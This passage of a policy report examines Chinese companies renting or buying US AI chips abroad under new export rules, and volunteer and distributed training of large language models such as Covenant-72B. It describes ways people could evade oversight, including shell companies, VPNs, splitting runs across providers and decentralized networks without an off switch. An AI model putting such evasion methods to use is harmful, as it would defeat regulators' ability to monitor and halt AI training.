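| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | 120 times |

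Tan reports an argument that INF Tech's cluster could fine-tune a frontier model but was orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. That seems to underestimate it. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, the cluster's 5,750 H100-equivalents could repeat V3's training run in about 20 days. At that efficiency, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take around 20 months, so finishing it in three months would need about seven times as many chips.

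A Chinese company can also have a foreign subsidiary buy the chips and put them in its own data center or in rented space. The parent company's engineers may use the chips exactly as they would rented ones, but no independent cloud company can end their access. The purchase is an ordinary export of goods, so the old opinions on cloud computing don't protect it.

### How much compute is involved?

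*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets an upper and a lower bound on that amount. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main American chip suppliers sold from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. The American frontier labs use around 5 million of these, leaving 11 million. After sorting through a remaining group of smaller Nvidia customers, King concludes that about 9 million are available for rent worldwide.

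This is a limit on supply, and Chinese companies would reach it only if they rented all of those chips. The lower bound of about 670,000 is the total from deals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the real number is probably close to it. The real number could be lower, because some of the reported clusters were still under construction.

ChinaTalk instead ran a simulation, using a range of sizes for each known cluster and a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The median estimate was 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle. The newsletter asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none gave a figure.

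The two estimates draw on much of the same reporting, so their rough agreement only mildly supports either one. Still, they suggest that renting matters at least as much as smuggling. ChinaTalk's median for rented compute is more than twice its own figure for smuggled chips, and King's lower bound is about equal to Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate.

King calculates that rented chips could already add over 60% to China's AI compute, but the percentage depends on which chips count as China's own. If the total includes the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled, as well as legal imports and domestic chips, 670,000 rented ones add about 36%.

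People also disagree about how useful the rented chips are. ChinaTalk says that latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, probably prevents Chinese companies from using them for large-scale training. A reader commented that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a more likely obstacle. The reader seems to be right to doubt the latency explanation, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data very quickly with each other, but an engineer in Beijing can start the run and check its progress over an ordinary connection. Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia.

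The only public figure for chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought is much vaguer. *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (Freifeld, 2026) cites an unnamed industry source with knowledge of the supply chain, who estimates that exporters shipped hundreds of thousands during the year when BIS's position was unclear. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this "a HUGE problem" and thought the purchases were very likely large. If the number were 200,000 and all were B200s, they would be equivalent to 500,000 H100s. But one anonymous source is weak evidence, and adding this figure to the rental estimates could count some chips twice, because ChinaTalk's total already includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad.

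Satellite images help measure data centers but don't show who uses them. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that one campus in Johor holds the equivalent of 584,000 H100s and lists the chips' owner as unknown. That is nearly twelve times a middle-tier country's quota under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, although the quota excluded approved cloud companies' chips, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025).

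### What the November rule is likely to change

Every large deal in the table is far above the new limit, so the rule covers the arrangements that matter most for training. The Straits Times expects it to hurt Chinese companies that train models in Malaysia and Thailand. The extent of the harm depends on how many licenses BIS grants. In May, BIS tolerated chips that Chinese subsidiaries had already installed, but the rule seems to end that.

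An operator that ignores the 90-day deadline will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. That is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs new Nvidia chips every year, but a weaker one to a company that already has enough chips or expects to buy Chinese ones next.

A hobbyist, a university group or a small start-up can keep renting chips, even from within China, because it would take about 95 eight-GPU servers to reach the limit. It is less clear whether a marketplace operator must add up the compute it provides to all its Chinese customers. Wiley's summary of the rule refers to compute provided to "an entity", and Morrison Foerster's to "companies". If the limit covers all customers combined, 95 Chinese start-ups renting one server each could push a data center over it, although none of them could train a large model.

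The rule also gives Chinese companies a reason to rent in the United States, where it doesn't apply. Tan warned of this six months earlier and argued for closing both gaps at once. The Remote Access Security Act would allow that by treating remote access as an export. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The House has since passed a revised version, which the Senate was considering when *Closing the Remote Access Loop* appeared in Issues in Science and Technology.

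### Checking who the customer is

The rule, as Johnson quotes it, now requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers". They must check whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. A Singaporean start-up with a Singaporean director may therefore still count as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen.

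In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, reasoned that the government controlled exports of chips that were also in American cloud data centers, so it had to consider access through the cloud too, Nover reported in *Enter the cloud wars*. The proposal never took effect. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues for a broader system in which providers verify every user's identity and report it to federal authorities.

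Tan lists several ways around such checks. Shell companies can hide who owns a customer, a virtual private network can disguise where the customer is, and a company can spread its work over several clusters so that no provider sees the total. Spreading the work is much easier when running models than when training them, because each copy of a trained model works independently.

Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers do, partly for privacy, though they have the technical means. BIS can't do much of the checking itself. The US Government Accountability Office has found that BIS already struggles to enforce the rules on hardware, so most of the work would fall to providers, which lose a paying customer whenever they find a problem. These checks should still work fairly well against the biggest customers, since it is hard to rent 36,000 chips for years without the provider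 learning who is paying. They will be weaker against a company that needs only one or two thousand chips.

*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, an intermediary, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to chips. Nvidia and BIS could not tell from Megaspeed's purchase of the chips who was using them.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

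Morrison Foerster thinks the November rule's statements on this can be disputed. Operators who rented to Chinese companies have a good argument, because BIS had said twice that providing computing power wasn't subject to its rules, and it needed a new regulation to change that. In May 2026, Tan called the rentals "perfectly legal", and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* says they were generally considered legal.

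The government's position is stronger for subsidiaries because BIS says the 2023 license requirement never lapsed. However, The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* describes the subsidiaries' position in the year before the May 2026 guidance as ambiguous.

The hardest cases are probably clusters that a cloud company bought for a single Chinese tenant. The tenant formally receives only a service, but the government could argue that the tenant was the real buyer if it chose the hardware, reserved all of it for most of its useful life and paid enough to cover the purchase. Such a dispute would depend heavily on the contracts, few of which are public.

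### What Southeast Asia stands to lose

Chinese cloud and platform companies account for about 30% of demand from the biggest cloud operators in East and Southeast Asia outside mainland China, according to McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover*. Three months before the rule, Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) described Chinese companies expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

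The region's governments have responded cautiously. They have little choice in the short term because China can't yet supply enough AI chips to replace Nvidia's, but they may have more choice later. Tan warns that the cost of checking customers could push foreign data centers toward Chinese hardware, and that host countries will resent American control over facilities on their soil. The rule's exemption for American cloud companies could add to that resentment.

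### Is renting safer because access can be cut off?

Some analysts have argued that the United States should prefer renting to exporting. Once a chip is in China, Washington can't get it back, but a cloud provider can close an account in minutes and rent the same chips to someone else. While the account is open, American companies earn money from it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the US government collect information from American providers about foreign users, so agencies might learn what Chinese developers are building. Tan thinks this may be why Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries.

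The argument that access can be cut off is convincing for running models, because a chatbot on rented chips stops working when the account closes. It is much less convincing for training, because the tenant can download the finished model and keep it even if a cutoff prevents further training. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster could in principle complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than six weeks.

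The US government's control over rentals also depends on who owns the chips. It can give orders to an American provider but can only pressure a Malaysian one, mostly by threatening its future supplies. A Chinese subsidiary with its own servers has no reason to cut itself off. A provider must also know which customers are Chinese before it can close their accounts.

Tan adds that the government can use a sudden cutoff only once. Afterward, Chinese companies would avoid depending on American chips, and Beijing could retaliate with its control over rare earths and magnets, as it did in 2025. Supporters of cloud controls reply that unlimited renting already weakens Washington's position, because a company that can rent Blackwells in Johor has less need for a license to import H200s.

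Renting is therefore a safer alternative to exporting when an American company owns the chips, knows its customer and mainly sells capacity for running models. Much of the offshore compute that Chinese companies have used doesn't meet these conditions. The November rule may, perhaps unintentionally, move some of it to American data centers. The government could see more of it there and cut it off more easily, but only if Congress or BIS first finds a legal basis for doing so.

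## Can volunteers train a large model together over the internet?

Independent hardware owners have trained language models together over the internet, and the largest finished one, Covenant-72B, performs about as well as a good open model from 2023. But each contributor had to supply at least eight B200 GPUs, a server that few hobbyists could afford to buy, or even rent for long. People with gaming cards have also trained a model together, using about 1/300 as much computation as Covenant-72B.

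Starting in the 1990s, the volunteer computing project SETI@home attracted more than 5 million computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, according to Gensyn, a company that works on decentralized AI. Such projects hand out separate pieces of work, which each home computer can finish without exchanging data with the others. Training is harder to divide because every step builds on the combined results from all the machines in the previous one.

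### The bandwidth problem

Training a model like DeepSeek v3 over home connections would take about 5,000 years by Epoch AI's estimate, because participants would spend eight days exchanging updates after each of 235,000 steps. There are two obvious ways to shorten this. If participants exchange updates every 500 steps, they do so only 470 times. If they also send 4 bits per parameter where they used to send 32, each exchange takes about 25 hours:

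470 exchanges × 25 hours ≈ 16 months.

So the communication time falls by a factor of 4,000, to just over a year. This estimate excludes computation time and the loss in quality, which is considerable for some methods. It also assumes that every participant can hold a complete copy of the model. Training a model with 671 billion parameters takes nearly 11 terabytes of GPU memory at 16 bytes per parameter, so the participants would have to be data centers.

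### Inner and outer steps

In ordinary data-parallel training, the machines average their gradients after every step. This keeps their copies of the model identical, but no machine can start the next step until the slowest one has sent its gradients.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets the copies drift apart for a while. It works like this:

1. All participants start from the same parameters.
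2. Each one trains alone on its own data for a set number of steps, called inner steps.
3. Each one subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones. The difference summarizes everything it learned in those steps.
4. The participants average their differences and use the result to update the starting parameters. This is the outer step, and everyone begins the next round from the new parameters.

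Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and three participants move it to 0.94, 0.97 and 0.91. The differences are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09, which average 0.06. Subtracting that from 1.00 gives 0.94, the plain average of the three results. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so if a parameter has moved in the same direction for several rounds, the outer step pushes it further that way. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, recall that momentum greatly improved the model compared with plain averaging.

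The 2023 experiments used up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss in quality, but the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI calculates from later Google research that going from one participant to eight reduces quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single data center to train an equally good model. This extrapolates far beyond eight participants, and nobody has tried training with 10,000.

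### Sending less of each update

Developers can also make the updates smaller by rounding the numbers or by leaving most of them out. In 2024, participants training Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, rounded each number they sent to 8 bits.

Covenant-72B combined both methods with DiLoCo's inner steps. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how each participant divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. A number took up 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 for its position in the block, so the update shrank by a factor of

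(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps, which brings the total reduction to about 4,400.

Throwing away 98% of the numbers would normally do a lot of damage, because many small adjustments in the same direction add up to a large one. Error feedback prevents most of this damage. Each participant stores whatever it didn't send, reduces it by 5%, and adds it to its next update. If a parameter needs an adjustment of 0.01 every round, the stored amount grows to about 0.02, then almost 0.03, until it is among the 64 largest in its block and gets sent.

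Nous Research, which trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience, instead has participants exchange a very small amount of data after every step. Its *Democratizing AI* compares the method to JPEG, the image format. A JPEG file describes a picture as a sum of waves and leaves out the ones that hardly matter. Nous Research does the same with each machine's momentum, the running average of its recent gradients, and sends only the strongest waves. It later found that it could also leave out the waves' size and send only a plus or minus sign for each. Machines download the results of one step while they calculate the next.

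The published figures don't make clear how well this works over ordinary connections. In Lidin and colleagues' measurements, 20 participants computed for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. INTELLECT-1 had needed 8.3 minutes for a model a seventh of the size. The paper lists the participants' connection speeds as at most 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading the other 19 participants' updates would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, but 75 seconds at 500 megabytes per second. The speeds are therefore probably in megabytes. If so, the participants' connections were many times faster than those people have at home.

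### Training without waiting

With plain DiLoCo, the connection is idle during the inner steps and then carries the whole update at once while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times, so a participant can keep training while sending a fragment. Epoch AI thinks this could have eliminated most of INTELLECT-1's waiting time and allowed a model about twice as large.

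Participants' machines still have to synchronize, so a slow or broken one delays everyone. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reduces the delay by requiring only approximate agreement between machines. Its experiments used models with up to about a billion parameters.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo goes further by letting groups of chips, called learners, each train at their own pace and send fragments to a central synchronizer. The synchronizer waits for a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one, and then a little longer in case others are nearly ready. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. If a learner breaks down, the others carry on, and the failed learner picks up the latest parameters when it returns.

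The short extra wait was essential. In a test with chips of different speeds, a synchronizer that always waited for all eight learners produced a model that averaged 37.6 on image tasks. Waiting for only one learner lowered the score to 25.7, and adding the short extra wait raised it to 37.0. Without the extra wait, the synchronizer often updated the model from a single learner's work.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds on average. Training with eight learners spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue without the failed chips and 27% for conventional training that couldn't. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

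The quality results are better than Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 suggests. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks when trained with eight learners and 70.1 when trained conventionally. In the same paper, about 20 times as much compute raised the average by ten points, so losing a factor of 1.5 in compute should have lowered it by more than a point. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that eight well-run groups lose little quality.

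*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Even 0.84 gigabits per second is 14 times the upload speed of a typical home. Google also owned all the hardware and could trust it, so this was distributed training, not decentralized training, in which many independent owners contribute.

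### Splitting the model across machines

All of these methods require every participant to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, Covenant-72B needed 1.15 terabytes of memory for training, and eight B200 GPUs have 1.44 terabytes. The participants still had to move the store of unsent adjustments in and out of GPU memory to make room.

The alternative is to give each machine only a few of the model's layers. Each machine processes the intermediate results from the previous one and passes them on, and during training the gradients travel back the same way. A gaming card can then help train a model far too large for it. The drawback is that the machines must exchange data for every batch. Snewin calculates that in a model with 7.5 billion parameters, the results for one text of about 4,000 tokens take up 67 megabytes. Sending them takes about five seconds at 100 megabits per second.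 For a model with 32 layers on 32 machines, these transfers would add up to almost three minutes before the machines could start calculating gradients, and training takes hundreds of thousands of such passes.

SWARM, a 2023 method, relies on the fact that slow connections hinder the training of large models less than small ones. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data sent between them but quadruples the calculation, so machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating. SWARM also lets several machines hold the same layers, so that work can go to another machine if one disappears.

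Pluralis Research built on this with its Protocol Models, in which each layer's results can vary in only a limited number of ways. A machine can then send those results using up to 100 times less data. In Snewin's example, the five seconds would fall to 0.05. The receiving machine can reconstruct the results exactly because the restriction is part of the model from the start. Pluralis trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way and found that it performed about as well as a standard design of the same size. Machines that hold the same layers must also average their gradients, which Pluralis compresses by a factor of 64.

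Orion-100B, from the company Macrocosmos, is probably the largest model anyone has split up over the internet. Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that data-parallel projects such as Covenant's can't train a model larger than the smallest participant's memory allows. Macrocosmos divided 100 billion parameters among a chain of 16 A100s and ran three such chains, 48 chips in all, in five American data centers. It compressed the results passed between machines from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. Training ran at about 65% of the speed the same chips would reach side by side.

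That is impressive for a model of this size, but Macrocosmos stopped training to save money after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens. At 9,000 tokens per second, the system would need almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did. Orion was a test of the system, and the resulting model is of no use as a language model. Cruz also stresses that 16 rented A100s cost about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for the eight B200s that Covenant required. However, the B200s are better value because they have about four times the computing power. Orion does make joining cheaper, because one participant needs only one A100, at $1.25 an hour.

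### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning is much easier to do over the internet than the initial training on text. The model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes the reasoning behind the better ones more likely. Most of the work is writing answers, which each machine can do without communicating with the others.

An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up tens of kilobytes, while a single 4-bit update for a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. Participants have to download new versions of the model, but they can keep working with one that is two to five steps old while the next downloads. If a machine drops out, the project loses only the answers that machine hadn't finished.

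Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used this approach in 2025. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes contributed to further training of QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The machines that wrote answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, partly by design. Prime Intellect discarded answers to problems that the model always or never solved, because it could learn nothing from them, and had the network write more.

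The method only works on a model that can already solve some of the problems. INTELLECT-2's contributors could start with one because Alibaba had paid for the earlier training, which requires far more communication between machines, and published the result. Decentralization isn't always the best choice even for this later stage, since Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting. Nous Research has kept using its network, Psyche, for work on existing models. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes Hermes 4.3 as the company's first production model to get all of its later training on Psyche, using machines spread across several data centers.

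### The main runs

These projects are lawful, and most aim to make AI more accessible. For example, Lidin and colleagues released Covenant-72B under the permissive Apache license, and Nous Research says its mission is to open-source its models.

The table lists the main attempts to train a model from scratch. Its FLOP figures use a standard approximation, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

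| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 nodes at once, approved | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved providers | Data-center servers |
| Pluralis (2025) | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | 303, open to anyone | Over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs |
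| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, open to anyone | At least 8 B200s each |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | One company | 48 rented A100s |

When Covenant-72B appeared in March 2026, it had used more compute than any other decentralized training run. Orion has more parameters, and the blockchain company 0G says its DiLoCoX training framework has handled a model with 107 billion parameters. Covenant-72B used about a seventh of DeepSeek v3's compute, and it would have needed about 20 times as much as it used to reach even the EU's threshold.

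Lidin and colleagues tested every model in their comparison on MMLU, the best-known of their benchmarks. It is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Where it was trained | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Consilience | Internet | 24.2 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 32.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Data center | 41.7 |
| LLM360 K2, 65 billion parameters | Data center | 65.5 |
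| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Data center | 65.6 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 67.1 |

Covenant-72B also did slightly better than the large Llama 2 on a set of easy science questions, and worse on the other five tests. This is a good result for Covenant, since Llama 2 had almost twice as many training tokens. But the comparison is also flattering, because Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and developers have since learned to select much better training text. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have been pleased to play with such a model in 2023 or 2024, and calls it a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

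Nobody trained the same model on the same text in a data center, so the comparison can't show how much the slow connections reduced quality. The paper attributes the remaining differences mainly to data and training recipes, which is plausible but unproven at this size. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 matches the overall ability of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. This also suggests that the loss in quality was modest.

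Consilience scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests, even though it used almost five times as much compute. Nous Research had planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens, but the version in the comparison had been trained on 6% of that. The company had also left out the usual final stage of training on higher-quality text, because it thought that stage might make the model less creative. The last version that PsycheFoundation lists dates from August 2025. Nous Research said in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run had proved the network could train at this scale, and that the company was moving on to several smaller experiments.

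### Whose hardware was it?

The runs with the most compute used data-center chips almost exclusively. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reports that contributors to INTELLECT-1 had to rent H100s selected by Prime Intellect, at around $20 an hour. The company promised to let them use their own hardware later. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* explains that Psyche's operators screened its first providers. Consilience was designed to fit on a single server with eight data-center GPUs. Covenant was open to anyone, but Cruz points out that almost nobody could take part at $50 an hour.

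Pluralis' training run for a 7.5-billion-parameter model is the main exception. Its 303 participants contributed more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs over about three weeks, and many had connections slower than 100 megabits per second. That averages almost six GPUs each, so some participants must have had several machines, which they may have rented. Pluralis doesn't say how many of the GPUs were in people's homes.

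The model learned about as well as a centrally trained one would have from the same amount of text, but that amount was small. The whole run took 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which three H100s could do in the same three weeks at 30% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Participants came and went, so the 1,700 GPUs weren't all working at once, but the network must still have wasted most of their capacity.

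Smaller projects are trying to bring in home users. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, from 2026, is a set of random starting values for a model with 658 million parameters, which volunteers are supposed to train together. That is close to the 600 million limit Epoch AI calculates for a 60-megabit connection if participants exchange full updates after every step, with ten minutes allowed for each exchange. Macrocosmos lets people join a training network from home computers, but says it can't yet train a model of Orion's size there at an acceptable speed. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model*, an enthusiastic article on a site that covers the cryptocurrency behind the network, reports that 128 outside machines joined one run within minutes. This would show that strangers' computers can quickly form a network, but not that they can train a useful model.

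### Faulty and dishonest participants

Volunteers' machines often fail. Snewin describes participants dropping out while others were averaging their gradients. If three machines each handle a third of the numbers and one drops out, that third isn't averaged, and the machines' copies of the model begin to differ. Some machines averaged with only 10% of their peers. Failures were so frequent that Pluralis accepted the errors and had the machines average some of their parameters after every fifth step to bring the copies closer together.

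Dishonest participants are harder to deal with. A participant who is paid for gradients can save money by sending random numbers, and a saboteur can send harmful ones. In June 2025, Macrocosmos opened a training run for a planned 15-billion-parameter model to the public, and the system collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. The company went back to a model a tenth of the size and spent most of the next year running more than 700 experiments. Macrocosmos chose all of Orion's machines itself.

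Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet. A validator tests a sample of the participants' updates by checking whether each one improves the model's predictions. Each participant is assigned its own text, and its update should help more with that text than with other text. If it doesn't, the participant has probably copied someone else's work and gets a negative score. Gauntlet also scales down unusually large updates so that no participant can dominate the average.

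On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and the system used 16.9, leaving nearly a third unused. Some of the unused updates were low-quality or suspicious. Others came from spare participants, whom the developers kept in case some dropped out.

Such checks catch participants who skip work more easily than those who tamper subtly. Nous Research would like participants to repeat each other's calculations and compare the results, but two GPUs doing the same calculation rarely get exactly the same numbers, because rounding depends on the order of the operations. The comparison therefore has to allow small differences to avoid rejecting honest work, which would let an attacker alter the model slightly at every step. Nous Research calls practical verification an open problem, and Pluralis checked only whether participants were running the right software. Weak verification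 may be a more serious drawback for users of the finished model than a slightly lower benchmark score.

### Payment in tokens

Many of the participants are not really volunteers. Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards contributors with its own cryptocurrency, TAO. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour each, 20 participants would spend about $1,000 an hour in total, or over $700,000 a month, and few people would do that unpaid.

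Paying participants gives new ones a reason to join whenever others leave. But it also makes the supply of compute depend on the value of the tokens they are paid in and on what else they could do with their chips. Nous Research expects providers to leave at short notice for better-paid work and designed Psyche to cope with this. When fewer participants than planned joined Covenant-72B, its developers had to change the training schedule halfway through to reach their target number of training tokens.

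A blockchain doesn't remove every central point of control either. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage at Cloudflare, a large American internet company, and depended on the validator to choose which ones counted. Training also depends on the network's politics. An April blog post from the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), says the network had just come through a governance crisis and was planning a model with a trillion parameters. At 16 bytes each, the parameters would take up 16 terabytes during training, 11 times the memory of eight B200s. The network would have to split the model across machines or find participants whose machines have much more memory.

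## Could scattered hardware make limits on AI training unenforceable?

Volunteer networks are unlikely to catch up with the leading AI companies this decade, because the largest data centers have hundreds of times as much computing power. But legal thresholds are fixed, and volunteers could pass the EU's threshold within a few years. A company can also make a training run harder for a regulator to notice by spreading it over several data centers, though its sites and chip purchases would still leave plenty of traces.

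### Sites too large to hide

Laws that limit AI training depend on governments being able to find where it happens. The biggest sites are easy to find, and anyone with satellite images can watch them being built. The Anthropic-Amazon data center in New Carlisle, for example, can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the whole city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch AI puts the site's cost at $35 billion and its computing power at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents.

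A training run that triggers a legal duty can be much smaller. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about three months and draw about 14 megawatts, a little over 1% of New Carlisle's power. Many ordinary data centers use that much, so a regulator couldn't identify the cluster by its power use and would need sales records, a cloud provider's data or the developer's own report.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines whether governments could still halt dangerous AI development if they decided to. He gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must require large clusters that governments can monitor, and any model developers can train below the threshold must be harmless. Scattered hardware could undermine the first condition, and more efficient algorithms could undermine both.

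Some rules were written for developers who train in one large, tightly connected facility. Besides its limit for training runs, the now-revoked 2023 US executive order required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking bandwidth, as Ansari recounts. Reaching that speed takes about 50,000 H100s.

### One owner with many sites, or many owners

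In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) criticize policy writers for confusing distributed training, which OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, with decentralized training, which produced INTELLECT-1. The methods overlap, but a government that wants to regulate a distributed run can deal with a single company.

Companies distribute training mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest training runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that, if trends held, the largest run could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, more than three times the computing capacity of the New Carlisle data center.

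The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think scattered hardware poses little threat to oversight. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they point to research showing that only around a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity to train a frontier model, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. The article adds that a secret network would need new fiber-optic cables, whose construction would be easy to spot.

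Google's Decoupled DiLoCo needs only a small fraction of the bandwidth of conventional training, so the point about cables is much weaker than it was. The point about ownership still holds, because better algorithms don't help anyone else afford hundreds of thousands of chips.

Distributed training may matter more for export controls. Many of the chips smuggled into China are probably in small data centers, where until recently they were of little use for a large training run. If splitting training across eight well-connected groups of chips reduces quality as little as Google found, a Chinese company with several modest sites can get more out of them than the size of each one suggests. It still needs the same total number of chips, which is why Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant. They suggest that regulators focus more on memory bandwidth and the links inside a server.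 BIS has since added a limit on memory bandwidth, but only to decide which applications to sell chips to China get a case-by-case review.

Decentralized projects have far less money. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the startups in the field had raised about $145 million, or 0.4% of the cost of New Carlisle. They also reported a goal of matching o3, then one of OpenAI's best reasoning models, by the end of that year. Covenant-72B came out a few months after that deadline and only matched a model from 2023.

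Some developers explicitly want to weaken the advantage of large chip owners. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) notes that compute governance depends on the concentrated supply of chips, and says that a decentralized protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly". The aim is to let smaller groups train capable models. Success would also remove the bottleneck for any regulator who relies on it to oversee training.

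### Splitting runs to stay under a threshold

Of the three worries Kryś and colleagues raise, the most immediate is "compute structuring". In banking, structuring means breaking a large deposit into small ones to avoid a reporting requirement. An AI developer could likewise divide a training run among several cloud providers, so that none sees a workload large enough to report.

Splitting a training run among several providers wouldn't change the developer's duties under the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, because both laws count all the operations that went into a model, wherever they took place. But it could make a false declaration harder to catch, because regulators already depend on developers' own figures and each provider would know about only part of the run.

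Cloud providers can often tell training from other work by its power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers have done so with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who are trying to fool them. Kryś and colleagues think providers would have to share information to detect customers who split up training to evade limits, and say they don't know how likely anyone is to attempt this.

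### More capable models, and no off switch

Kryś and colleagues also worry that decentralized training will spread powerful capabilities, especially if the companies that now publish open-weight models stop doing so. So far it has added little, because anyone can already download models from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI that are far better than Covenant-72B.

Volunteers have a better chance of improving a published model through reinforcement learning, but the results are also mixed. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause could be a general problem with this kind of training rather than the scattered hardware.

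They also worry that nobody could shut down a decentralized model. An open-weight model is already hard to withdraw, but running one for millions of users takes data centers, which a government can order to stop. If participants coordinated directly with each other, they could train or run a model with nobody in charge, and another machine would replace any that dropped out.

No project had eliminated its off switch when Kryś and colleagues wrote, and Covenant-72B didn't either, because a court order to its validator or to Cloudflare could have interrupted the run. Developers' aim of removing the off switch is therefore a reasonable worry, but the projects that have trained the largest models still had one.

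### How much compute could volunteers muster?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest active network, Templar, which trained Covenant-72B, was running at about 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. A leading data center could train at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second, about 300 times as fast.

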